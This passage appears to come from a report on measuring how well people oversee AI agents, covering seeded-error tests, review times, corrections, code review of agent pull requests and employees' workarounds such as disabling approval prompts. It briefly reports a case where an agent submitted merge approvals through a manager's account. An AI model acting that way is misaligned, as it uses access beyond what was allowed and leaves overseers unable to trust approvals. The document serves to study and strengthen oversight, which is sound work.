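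Feedback should come soon after a miss and include the evidence that would have exposed the error. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of silent defects before they saw their scores and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they were better at recognising defects. But everyone received the scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

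The benefit may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence for seeding a few errors regularly rather than running an annual exercise.

Planted errors test only the stage of review that they enter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. Even if reviewers caught every error in those 50, they would miss any in the rest. To test the whole process, a deployer would have to plant errors before the automated monitoring and count how many reach a person.

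### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something they seldom encounter. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and others later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

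In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced most of this effect to a change in criterion rather than sensitivity. People could still tell the images apart but had become less ready to report a target. This shift is partly sensible, since the best threshold for overriding rises as errors become rarer. But someone who expects to find nothing may also stop searching too soon.

Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better agent's errors, even if they are as skilled as before. Experiments with many errors may also overstate how well reviewers catch them. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake's study contained a defect, and all of the documents in Wiles's experiment contained errors. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to normal work, and found the lowest catch rate of the three. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this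 to the rarity of errors.

Seeding makes errors more common, especially when the agent rarely makes them. If the retailer's agent makes 300 errors in 10,000 claims, adding 100 seeds raises the error rate only from 3% to about 4%. If a better agent makes ten errors in 10,000 claims, the same 100 seeds make errors about 11 times as common. Employees may then catch a larger share of the seeds than they would of real errors in an unseeded queue, so the test would overestimate how well teams without seeds catch errors.

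A deployer may want this side effect, since extra vigilance also helps catch real errors. But employees may only have become more suspicious, so the retailer should also check its false override rate whenever it starts or increases seeding.

### How many planted errors are enough

Small tests give rough answers. If employees catch 18 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The employees may be missing one error in 30 or nearly one in three. More seeds narrow the range:

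| Seeds planted | Seeds caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For 18 out of 20, that formula would give an upper limit above 100%. Even if employees catch all 20 seeds, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

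Comparisons between teams need even more seeds. Suppose Leeds catches 18 of 20 seeds and Bristol catches 14 of 20. A gap at least this large would appear nearly a quarter of the time even if the two offices were equally good, so the retailer would be wrong to retrain Bristol on this evidence. Individual scores are even less reliable, because 200 seeds a year across 40 employees is only five each.

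The intervals also assume that each seed is an independent test. Twenty copies of the same error show little about whether employees catch other errors, as the range from 8% to 75% in Dissanayake's study suggests. If one employee reviews all 20 seeds, the result describes only that employee. The retailer should spread the seeds across employees, shifts and types of error. It can also combine several months of results, as with audits.

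### What review time adds

Time per decision is easy to record and is somewhat related to catching errors. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But participants who found a defect then had to fix it, so some of the extra time resulted from catching the defect rather than helping them catch it.

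People who take longer over a review may not be paying more attention. In the study's preliminary interviews, one person described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked. Counting clicks or keystrokes is also a poor way to measure attention. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time on the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for participants who didn't fix it. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones, and eye tracking and heart-rate data did not do so reliably.

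Very short review times are more informative than longer ones, because there is a limit to how fast anyone can read. An employee who accepts 60 claims in two minutes has spent an average of two seconds on each. If the employee never opened the photographs included with those claims, the photographs can't have been checked. Accepting claims this quickly is evidence of a poor review, but not evidence that an error got through, because the agent's proposals may all have been correct.

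The retailer can use review times to decide which claims to audit. It might start with 150 accepted claims that employees decided unusually fast for that type of claim, and 150 that took a normal time. If the fast group contains many more errors, speed is a useful warning sign in that queue. If the two groups have similar error rates, employees may just be quick on claims that are easy to judge. A minimum review time would make review times useless as a warning sign, because employees could leave each claim open until the time had passed.

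## What do interruptions, edits and review comments reveal?

People often correct an agent without formally rejecting its work. A programmer may stop a coding agent halfway through a task, rewrite part of its code, or send it a message pointing out a mistake. These corrections usually contain more detail than a click on "accept" or "reject", so they can help a deployer learn what reviewers object to, although they can't be used to count the errors reviewers missed.

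### Five kinds of correction

| Correction | What it may suggest | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Interruption:** the user stops the agent while it is working | The agent is doing something wrong or unwanted | The agent is slow, or the user already has what they need |
| **Edit before acceptance:** the reviewer changes the output and then accepts it | The output was partly wrong | The reviewer prefers another style, or has new information |
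| **Repeated instruction:** the user tells the agent something they have told it before | The agent ignored the instruction, or the instruction is unclear | The agent keeps no memory between sessions, so the user has to repeat it |
| **Reversal after acceptance:** someone undoes work that a reviewer accepted | An error escaped | Requirements changed, or newer work replaced the old |
| **Taking the task back:** the user finishes the work without the agent | The agent can't do the task, or the user no longer trusts it | The agent has done its share, or the user wants to do the last step personally |

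Whether a message is a correction depends on what the agent had done before it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts a message as a correction if the person says the agent got something wrong, refuses or reverts its work, stops it early, or changes the approach because of what it did. A polite question also counts if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made. Giving the next step after the agent has finished, or adding information the agent could not have had, does not count. For example, a refund employee who tells the agent a serial number is correcting it if the number was already in the file, but not if the customer has just read it out over the phone.

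A deployer that counts only interruptions will miss most corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops. They pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, so interruptions were only about a tenth of all objections.

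The 46% is not an error rate, because a user may need three messages to get one fault fixed. A language model did the labelling, and developers who publish their sessions are probably not typical users, but the gap between 46% and 4.5% is too large for either problem to explain.

### Edit size and later reversal

A deployer can measure an edit by comparing the agent's logged output with the version the reviewer accepted. The simplest measure for code is the share of the agent's lines that the reviewer deleted or rewrote. If an agent writes 200 lines and the reviewer deletes 60 and rewrites 20, the edit size is 40%. Lines the reviewer adds need a separate count, since they may either fill in something the agent left out or introduce a new idea.

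The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing a refund from £50 to £500 adds one character, while renaming a variable may change 40 lines without affecting what the program does. A retailer whose agent handles refunds should therefore also record whether each edit changed the decision, the amount or only the wording of the message to the customer.

People also get the agent to do most of the rewriting. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, 59.4% of agent-written code reached a commit. Users deleted or left out about 30%, and the agents overwrote about 8% themselves, typically after a user had objected. Users rewrote only about 3% by hand, so a deployer that measured only hand edits would conclude that users changed very little.

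In sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the code it produced reached a commit, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the user also wrote some. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better when it wrote nearly everything, or users may have examined it less closely.

Later reversal is the share of accepted outputs that someone undoes within a fixed period, such as 30 days. As with errors discovered late, an output counts only after the full period has passed. For code, it also helps to compare the agent's work with human work in the same project, because programmers constantly rewrite some files, no matter who wrote them.

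Studies of agent-written code disagree about how well it lasts, partly because they measure different things. *Will It Survive?* (2026) describes several of these studies. Kraishan counted later changes to the most heavily edited file over 90 days and found that no agent's work needed more changes than human work, although people reversed changes by Devin, a coding agent, more often. Another study found that 3.68% of agents' changes led to a separate fix within 30 days, a higher share than for human changes. A third found that agent code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but needed more corrective maintenance.

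These findings can all be true, since code may stay in place for months and still need repairs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) re-examines one such comparison and argues that measurement choices determine the result. A deployer should at least distinguish between complete reversals, repairs and ordinary development.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is the largest published analysis of how people's supervision of a coding agent changes with experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

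Anthropic's interpretation is that people supervise agents differently once they turn off approval prompts. People who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can stop a bad action at the prompt. Without prompts, they have to watch the agent and step in.

This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause:

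| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The list covers only common reasons, so the percentages don't add up to 100%. The last three rows, which make up 19% of interruptions, are not complaints about the agent's work. Even the first row combines real corrections with information the agent may have had no way to know, and the *SWE-WhatIf* rules would separate the two.

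Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Automatic approval may have risen partly because every new user started with manual approval under Claude Code's settings at the time. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Users can interrupt an agent more often and still stop fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes in every 100 turns. A new user stops six of them at the permission prompt and two by interrupting. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off stops five by interrupting. The experienced user stops more than twice as many mistakes by interrupting, but misses five in total, while the new user misses two.

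Anthropic's logs do not measure missed errors, so they cannot show whether something like this happened. They are equally consistent with users supervising agents in a different way and with users supervising them less effectively.

The same problem affects the figures for Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled. This is consistent with appropriate reliance, since a better agent needs less correction, but the figures don't rule out overtrust. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with an error that both the employee and Claude missed would have counted as a success.

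Evidence from other sources is mixed. In Baumann's sessions, users pushed back about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or delegated nearly all of it, so those who delegated had not stopped paying attention. But people seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of the actions taken by customer-built agents on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but agents are also more likely to need help on complex tasks.

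### Who reviews agent-written code

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Other people can comment on it, approve it or ask for changes before someone merges it into the project. GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, keeps a public record of these steps, so researchers can study how people review agents' work without access to a company's logs.

Most agent-written pull requests have no recorded review by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had comments only from other AI agents, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. People therefore commented on about 16% of all the pull requests.

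That sounds alarming, but the projects account for much of it. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects:

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| At least one person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed it, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

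People took part about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the code, but in different ways. Across the full set of agent-written pull requests, 28% of human comments only steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a failed test. Another 7% were commands to other automated tools.

A reviewer who leaves a steering comment may still have read the code carefully, found the fault and wanted the agent to repair it. The remaining 65% of comments don't all show scrutiny, because they include messages such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues tried to separate such remarks from substantive criticism but gave up because the two overlapped too much. A deployer therefore learns little about how closely anyone read the code by counting human comments.

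Visible corrections are also uncommon among the changes that projects accept. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests written by agents. Of these, 79% had no visible feedback and no reviewer edits. In 8%, reviewers gave feedback that led to changes, and in another 8% they edited the code themselves. The rest were unclear.

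The rate of visible involvement varied by agent, from 59% for GitHub's Copilot to under 1% for OpenAI's Codex. The gap probably reflects how people use the two products as well as how carefully they check the agents' work. A developer who corrects an agent in a private session can then open a pull request that needs no further discussion, while another may make all the corrections in public.

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged the change in 78% of merged agent-written pull requests and 58% of merged human-written ones. If the submitter is a person who read the agent's code closely, the code has been reviewed, but not independently.

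### Risky changes and time to merge

In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) used two collections of pull requests from June and July 2025 to check whether reviewers take more care over changes to a project's infrastructure, meaning the files that control how its software is tested, packaged and released. Reviewers might be expected to, because a mistake there can affect everything the project releases and can disable the tests that should have caught it.

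| Share of merged pull requests with a review | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, first collection | 47.5% | 53.1% |
| Agent-written, second collection | 52.5% | 36.2% |
| Human-written, second collection | 72.2% | 73.4% |

The two collections give opposite results on whether people are more likely to review an agent's change when it involves infrastructure. The first collection lacked the necessary file records for nearly 95% of Claude Code's pull requests, so it covers a different mix of agents, which may be one reason for the difference. Neither result supports the idea that reviewers reliably reserve their attention for riskier changes.

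In both collections, agents' changes were reviewed less often than people's changes were in the second. Even among outside contributors who could not merge their own work, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents. This figure compares odds rather than probabilities, so if people's changes had a 73% chance of review, agents' changes would have about a 50% chance.

When agents changed both application code and infrastructure, between 43% and 56% of the merged changes had no review. The median time to merge was under 31 minutes for those changes and between 16 and 50 hours for reviewed ones.

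An agent-written change may wait two days and then get five minutes of review, so a long wait is not evidence of a long review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who said they were more likely to put off agent-written changes that arrived without a clear reason, evidence of testing or someone to take responsibility. A very quick merge is better evidence of a poor review, but half an hour is enough time to read a small change.

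Reviews may also have happened without leaving a record. A project's maintainer can read a change, decide it is fine and merge it without commenting. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same survey, reports that 61% of respondents said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. For AI-written code, 55% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human-written code. A reviewer who reasons through a case, or runs the code on their own computer, leaves no record of it in the pull request.

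People may overstate in surveys how carefully they work, so these answers aren't enough reason to dismiss the low review rates. They do show why a missing comment doesn't prove that nobody did a review. Reviews can also be overcounted, because a recorded approval may not come from a person. Manji (2026) found in *Who Approved This?* that 27% of merges over two weeks at one financial software company had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through a manager's account.

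### Does scrutiny fade with experience?

If supervision weakens over time, people who review many agent-written changes should become less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such changes in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Most of the other reviews contained comments without a verdict, rather than rejections.

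Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, with reviewers no longer looking closely after many uneventful reviews. They also consider that reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, or that a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval. They prefer habituation mainly because comments declined. They expect that a reviewer who simply trusted the agent more would approve more often but still inspect the code as thoroughly.

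But the number of comments depends on the quality of the code as well as on how carefully reviewers look. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would find less to criticise, so they would approve more and comment less. Developers did update the agents during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality. Also, only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), further weakens the case for habituation. It predicted that reviewers' comments would show signs of lower effort before approval rates rose. It confirmed the rise in approvals but did not find the predicted decline in the language of the comments, and the predicted order was mostly reversed.

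*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Agent-written pull requests still merged several times faster than human-written ones and attracted less discussion.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Yu and colleagues, because projects may have started to require a review for every change while individual reviewers spent less effort on each. The trend also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, and the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if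 that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues regard both choices as defensible.

The refund retailer could settle the question for its own staff by comparing results from audits, or from tests with planted errors, in employees' first and tenth months. If approvals rise but the share of errors missed stays flat, employees have adjusted to a better agent. If both rise, their supervision has weakened.

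### The Offloading Score

Employees who accept a proposal leave no correction, whether they studied it first or never read it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart by measuring how much of the work the person still does. Their method compares what someone did using AI with an estimate of what they would have done without it.

Software first records the person's keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen, and divides the recording into steps. A language model identifies the steps in which the person used AI. For each one, it writes out the steps that an average person would have needed to reach the same point alone. If the person took n steps in total and the counterfactual has m, the score is:

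Offloading Score = (m − n) / m

Suppose settling a refund claim by hand takes ten steps, such as opening the order, comparing the photographs and working out the amount. An employee who uses the agent but still checks the order and the photographs might take four steps and score (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. An employee who accepts the agent's proposal without reading it takes one step and scores 0.9, although both would have the same acceptance rate.

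Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The one-hour group scored 0.451 and the four-hour group 0.308, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

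The share of the final code written by AI also differed, at 15.2% in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group, but a difference like that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. This is some evidence that the Offloading Score is more sensitive than this much simpler measure, though 40 people are too few to be sure. Developers in the one-hour group also used the AI's output directly in 25.6% of recorded interactions, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group, and rejected it less often.

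The offloading score was a poor predictor of how well developers understood their programs. After the task, each developer answered ten questions about how their program worked. The correlation between the score and their results was only −0.145, where −1 means a perfect linear decline in understanding as offloading increases and 0 means no linear relationship. The score therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in understanding, and a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance among 40 people.

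The correlation strengthened to −0.440 after the researchers excluded about 30% of the participants, who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. Some of these developers said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, so they may have been learning from it. That hypothesis is reasonable, but removing people who don't fit a pattern nearly always makes the pattern look stronger. Someone would have to identify such users in advance, in a new group, before a deployer could treat any particular score as a sign of overreliance.

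The counterfactual is also uncertain. Human raters found over 85% of a sample of its steps at least moderately plausible, but it describes an average person. If an expert could have settled the refund claim in six steps, their work would still be compared with the average person's ten, which would exaggerate how much they had offloaded. Every step also counts equally, so skipping the fraud check lowers n no more than skipping a mouse click that the software recorded as a step.

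Deployers usually want people to offload work to agents, so an employee who lets the agent settle a simple late-delivery claim may score 0.9 and still be relying on it appropriately. The score would be more useful for comparing how employees handle claims of the same type and risk, with an audit to show whether those who check less also miss more errors. Collecting the score data would mean recording employees' screens and keystrokes, which is far more intrusive than logging their decisions, so a deployer might reasonably limit it to a short study with volunteers.

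## How can workarounds be found?

Workarounds often leave no record, or leave a record that looks like a normal review. To find them, a deployer has to compare the agent's log with other evidence, such as completed work, permission settings and what employees say and do.

### Avoiding the agent and avoiding the checks

Some workarounds avoid the agent, while others avoid the checks on it. At the refund retailer, they would leave different traces:

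| Workaround | What the employee does | What the agent's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task by hand | Settles the claim in the old system | Nothing |
| Using a personal AI account | Asks an outside chatbot about the claim and enters its answer | Nothing |
| Blanket permission | Lets the agent pay claims without asking | Payments with no approval |
| Bulk approval | Accepts a whole queue unread | Ordinary approvals, very close together |
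| Borrowed sign-off | Has a colleague approve without looking, or uses the colleague's account | An ordinary approval by a second person |

Employees who avoid the agent lose its benefits and may expose customers' data if they use an outside chatbot instead, while those who avoid the checks let the agent's errors through.

The same behaviour is not a workaround if the deployer has authorised it. Garner Health, for example, made Claude Code's auto mode the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic.

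Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone has authorised a practice. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans by the news site Cybernews, 59% said they used AI tools their employer had not approved. But 57% said their direct manager knew about this and supported it, MarketingProfs reports. A deployer therefore needs a written list of what is authorised, for which tasks and by whom, before it counts workarounds.

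### How many Claude Code users remove the prompts

Anthropic reported that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a standing rule that approves some system commands in advance. The rule allowed any command for 5% of active users, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule had therefore given the agent almost unlimited permission, perhaps without realising it. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

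Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Because this figure combines the two groups, the share who had ever switched off every prompt could be much lower. A quarter of interactive sessions, in which a person works with the agent directly, start with the prompts switched off, but a minority of heavy users could account for most of these sessions.

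These figures don't show how many people were breaking a rule. A programmer working alone on a personal project is both deployer and reviewer, and may reasonably decide to do without approval prompts, while an employee whose company requires approval may not.

One reason people work around checks is fatigue. Anthropic says that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. This comes from a customer story in an article promoting auto mode, but it is consistent with practitioners' complaints about having too much to review.

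Auto mode ignores the broadest standing rules, which would otherwise let commands skip its automated check. It doesn't delete these rules, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A deployer that checked only which mode people were using would miss the rules.

### How nurses worked around barcode scanners

Hospitals use barcode scanners to stop nurses from giving patients the wrong drug. The nurse scans the drug's packaging and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the order. The nurse can override the alert, or continue without a scan, by recording a reason. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff at five American hospitals got round these checks between 2003 and 2006.

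The researchers used five methods. They watched nurses giving drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings about the scanners, and helped one hospital systematically work out how the process could fail. They also analysed a month of override logs from four hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

The logs showed that nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of doses and the patient check 4.2% of the time. Many of these overrides were unavoidable because a barcode was torn or a wristband was missing. For 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan, which doesn't show whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. Koppel and colleagues used the logs to decide what to observe and ask about next.

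They found 15 types of workaround, in three groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step | 7 | A second nurse has to check a high-risk drug but confirms it without looking |
| Doing steps in the wrong order | 1 | A nurse records a drug as taken before the patient has swallowed it |
| Adding or changing a step without authorisation | 7 | A nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode attached to a doorframe or belt |

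Observation provided evidence of 13 of the 15 types of workaround but the logs of only three, probably because many workarounds produce normal records. A copied barcode scans just as well as the one on the patient's wrist, so the computer records a successful check even if the nurse is at the wrong bed. A hospital that relied on its override rate would have counted these scans as compliance.

Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes of the workarounds, many of them faults in the equipment or in how the hospital had organised the work. Some computer carts were too big to enter patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see the alerts. Batteries ran out. Some barcodes were unreadable because labels reminding staff to scan had been stuck over them. Pharmacies sent tablets in a different strength from the one ordered, so the dose on the barcode didn't match.

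Overtrust also led some nurses to stop reading drug labels, because they relied on the scanner to catch any mistake. Adding one check can therefore cause people to skip others. If a retailer adds an automated fraud filter, for example, employees might stop opening the photographs.

Most causes led to several workarounds. Slow or awkward scanning procedures, for example, contributed to 14 of the 15 types. If a hospital had only removed the copied barcodes from the doorframes, nurses would still have had the same reason to save time and might have found another way.

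None of the workarounds was malicious, and some, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan it, may have helped patients. Koppel and colleagues concluded that repeating the rules might not help, and that with rare exceptions "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it." If the retailer's photographs take half a minute to load, making them load faster may get more employees to open them than reminders would.

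The scanners were still useful. Over one year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently changed their planned action after 23,828 alerts. The study didn't measure how often each workaround occurred or which ones harmed patients, so it is better evidence of how workarounds arise than of how much harm they do.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, found that hospitals still had trouble with unusable barcodes, inflexible systems, and procedures that didn't fit nurses' work.

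### Workarounds reported years after introduction

A deployer that looks for workarounds only soon after launch may miss those that develop later. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 papers by how long each hospital had used its software when researchers collected the data. Workarounds were a common theme only in studies of systems in use for at least five years.

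The review compares different systems studied at different times, so it doesn't show that workarounds take five years to develop. Almost half of the studies took place in the first six months, and researchers who evaluate a new system may not ask about workarounds. The hospitals in Koppel's study had used their scanners for at most about five years, and nurses there already had many workarounds.

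Newton and colleagues also found that no study done more than two years after a system's introduction reported on activities such as collecting users' feedback or monitoring the system. They take this as a sign that hospitals rarely continue these activities long term. If so, workarounds may become established just as hospitals stop looking for them. A deployer would do better to repeat its checks every year and after any major change to the agent.

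### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Surveys give some idea of how often people avoid their employer's AI tools, though most cover AI in general rather than agents.

People may avoid AI by doing the work themselves. WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, surveyed 2,050 office workers at large companies in 14 countries. Its *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) reports that 54% had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand in the past 30 days. The company calls this "outright rejection", but the figure includes people who did it only once, and some tasks are quicker by hand. In WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), a survey of 2,037 Americans who use AI at work, 50.2% said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken manually.

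People may also use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved, often called shadow AI. Estimates of how many do so vary widely. Microsoft found in late 2025 that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* reports on a Deloitte survey of 25,000 UK workers, published in September 2026. In that survey, 63% of workers had used generative AI for work, and nearly a third of users said their employer didn't know they used it, which is about one in five of all the workers surveyed.

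Both figures could be right. Microsoft asked whether people had used an unapproved tool, and Deloitte asked whether their employer knew about their use. An employer can know about a tool without approving it. The period a survey covers also affects its results. In WalkMe's survey of large companies, 45% of workers had used an unapproved tool in the past 30 days, which would leave out anyone who had tried one earlier and stopped. All three firms sell products or advice that companies might buy in response to such findings.

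The largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among employees who used AI, 48% said they had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool. In answer to another question, 56% said they had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, so many may not have realised they were working around any rule.

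Among employees who used AI and said their organisation had banned generative AI, 67% had broken the rules, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may therefore be ineffective.

However, the comparison leaves out employees who don't use AI, including anyone who stopped because of a ban. Suppose a ban cuts the number of AI users in an office from 60 to 15. If 67% of those 15 break the rules, that is 10 people, compared with 20 people (33% of 60) without the ban. The ban would have halved the number of people breaking the rules while doubling the percentage of AI users who break them. The 67% also comes from a small part of the sample, since only 6% of employees reported a ban.

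Knowing why people use unapproved tools is more useful to a deployer than knowing exactly how many do. Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* describes a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, of 1,005 workers at American companies with at least 500 employees. Among those who used personal AI accounts for work, 53% preferred their own tool, 39% said getting a tool from their employer was too slow or difficult, and 33% said their employer's tools didn't fit their needs.

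Other people hide their use because of what it might suggest about them. ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* reports that in Deloitte's survey, 23% thought using AI carried a stigma and 64% worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs. A better tool would help employees who find the official one slow, but might do little for those who fear being replaced.

### Matching completed work to the agent's log

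The refund retailer could start by matching its list of settled claims to the agent's log by claim number. It should look for unmatched entries in both, because some workarounds leave a settled claim with no agent record and others leave an agent record with no matching decision. Comparing sign-offs with staff rotas can also reveal some that were borrowed.

| Mismatch | Possible workaround | Innocent explanation |
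|---|---|---|
| A settled claim with no agent proposal | An employee did it by hand or used a personal AI account | The agent was down, or was not allowed to handle the claim |
| An abandoned proposal for a claim settled elsewhere | An employee overrode the agent without recording it | The customer telephoned with new information |
| An agent payment with no approval | Someone removed the approval step | The retailer pays small refunds automatically |
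| An approval by someone who was not at work | A colleague used their account | The rota is out of date |

Suppose Bristol settled 4,000 eligible claims in a month and the log has proposals for 3,600 of them. If the agent was down for 250 of the other 400, the retailer has 150 left to explain. If 120 of those involve suspected fraud, the retailer should check how well the agent handles fraud before blaming its employees.

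Matching can't distinguish a claim that an employee settled alone from one they settled with a personal chatbot, because the employee types in the result in both cases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that organisations may struggle to detect unapproved AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Matching also depends on complete records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists logging across distributed infrastructure as a common difficulty, so a gap in the log could be a technical fault rather than a workaround.

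### Auditing permissions and approval times

The next step is to compare the permissions people have with those the deployer has authorised. A single inspection would miss someone who switches the prompts off only for certain sessions, but this would be visible in the permissions recorded in the log. The log should also show which actions relied on a broad permission, because an employee who has such a permission but never uses it is a risk and hasn't avoided a check.

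A permissions audit can't detect people who leave the prompts on and approve everything unread. The retailer can look for them by searching the log for bursts of approvals too fast for anyone to have read the claims. Almost identical gaps between approvals may mean that a script was approving the claims.

A burst of approvals is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove a workaround, because the employee may have read all the claims first and then approved them together. The search also misses people who approve claims unread at a normal pace and colleagues who sign off a single claim without looking.

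### Comparing teams and shifts

Workarounds often spread within a team, so comparing teams that handle similar claims can reveal them. If 4% of Leeds's claims have no agent record and 20% of Bristol's do, the retailer should ask what is different in Bristol. The cause may be a slow connection or a manager who distrusts the agent. Comparing shifts can help too, and would probably have exposed the operators in Bainbridge's example who switched to manual control at night.

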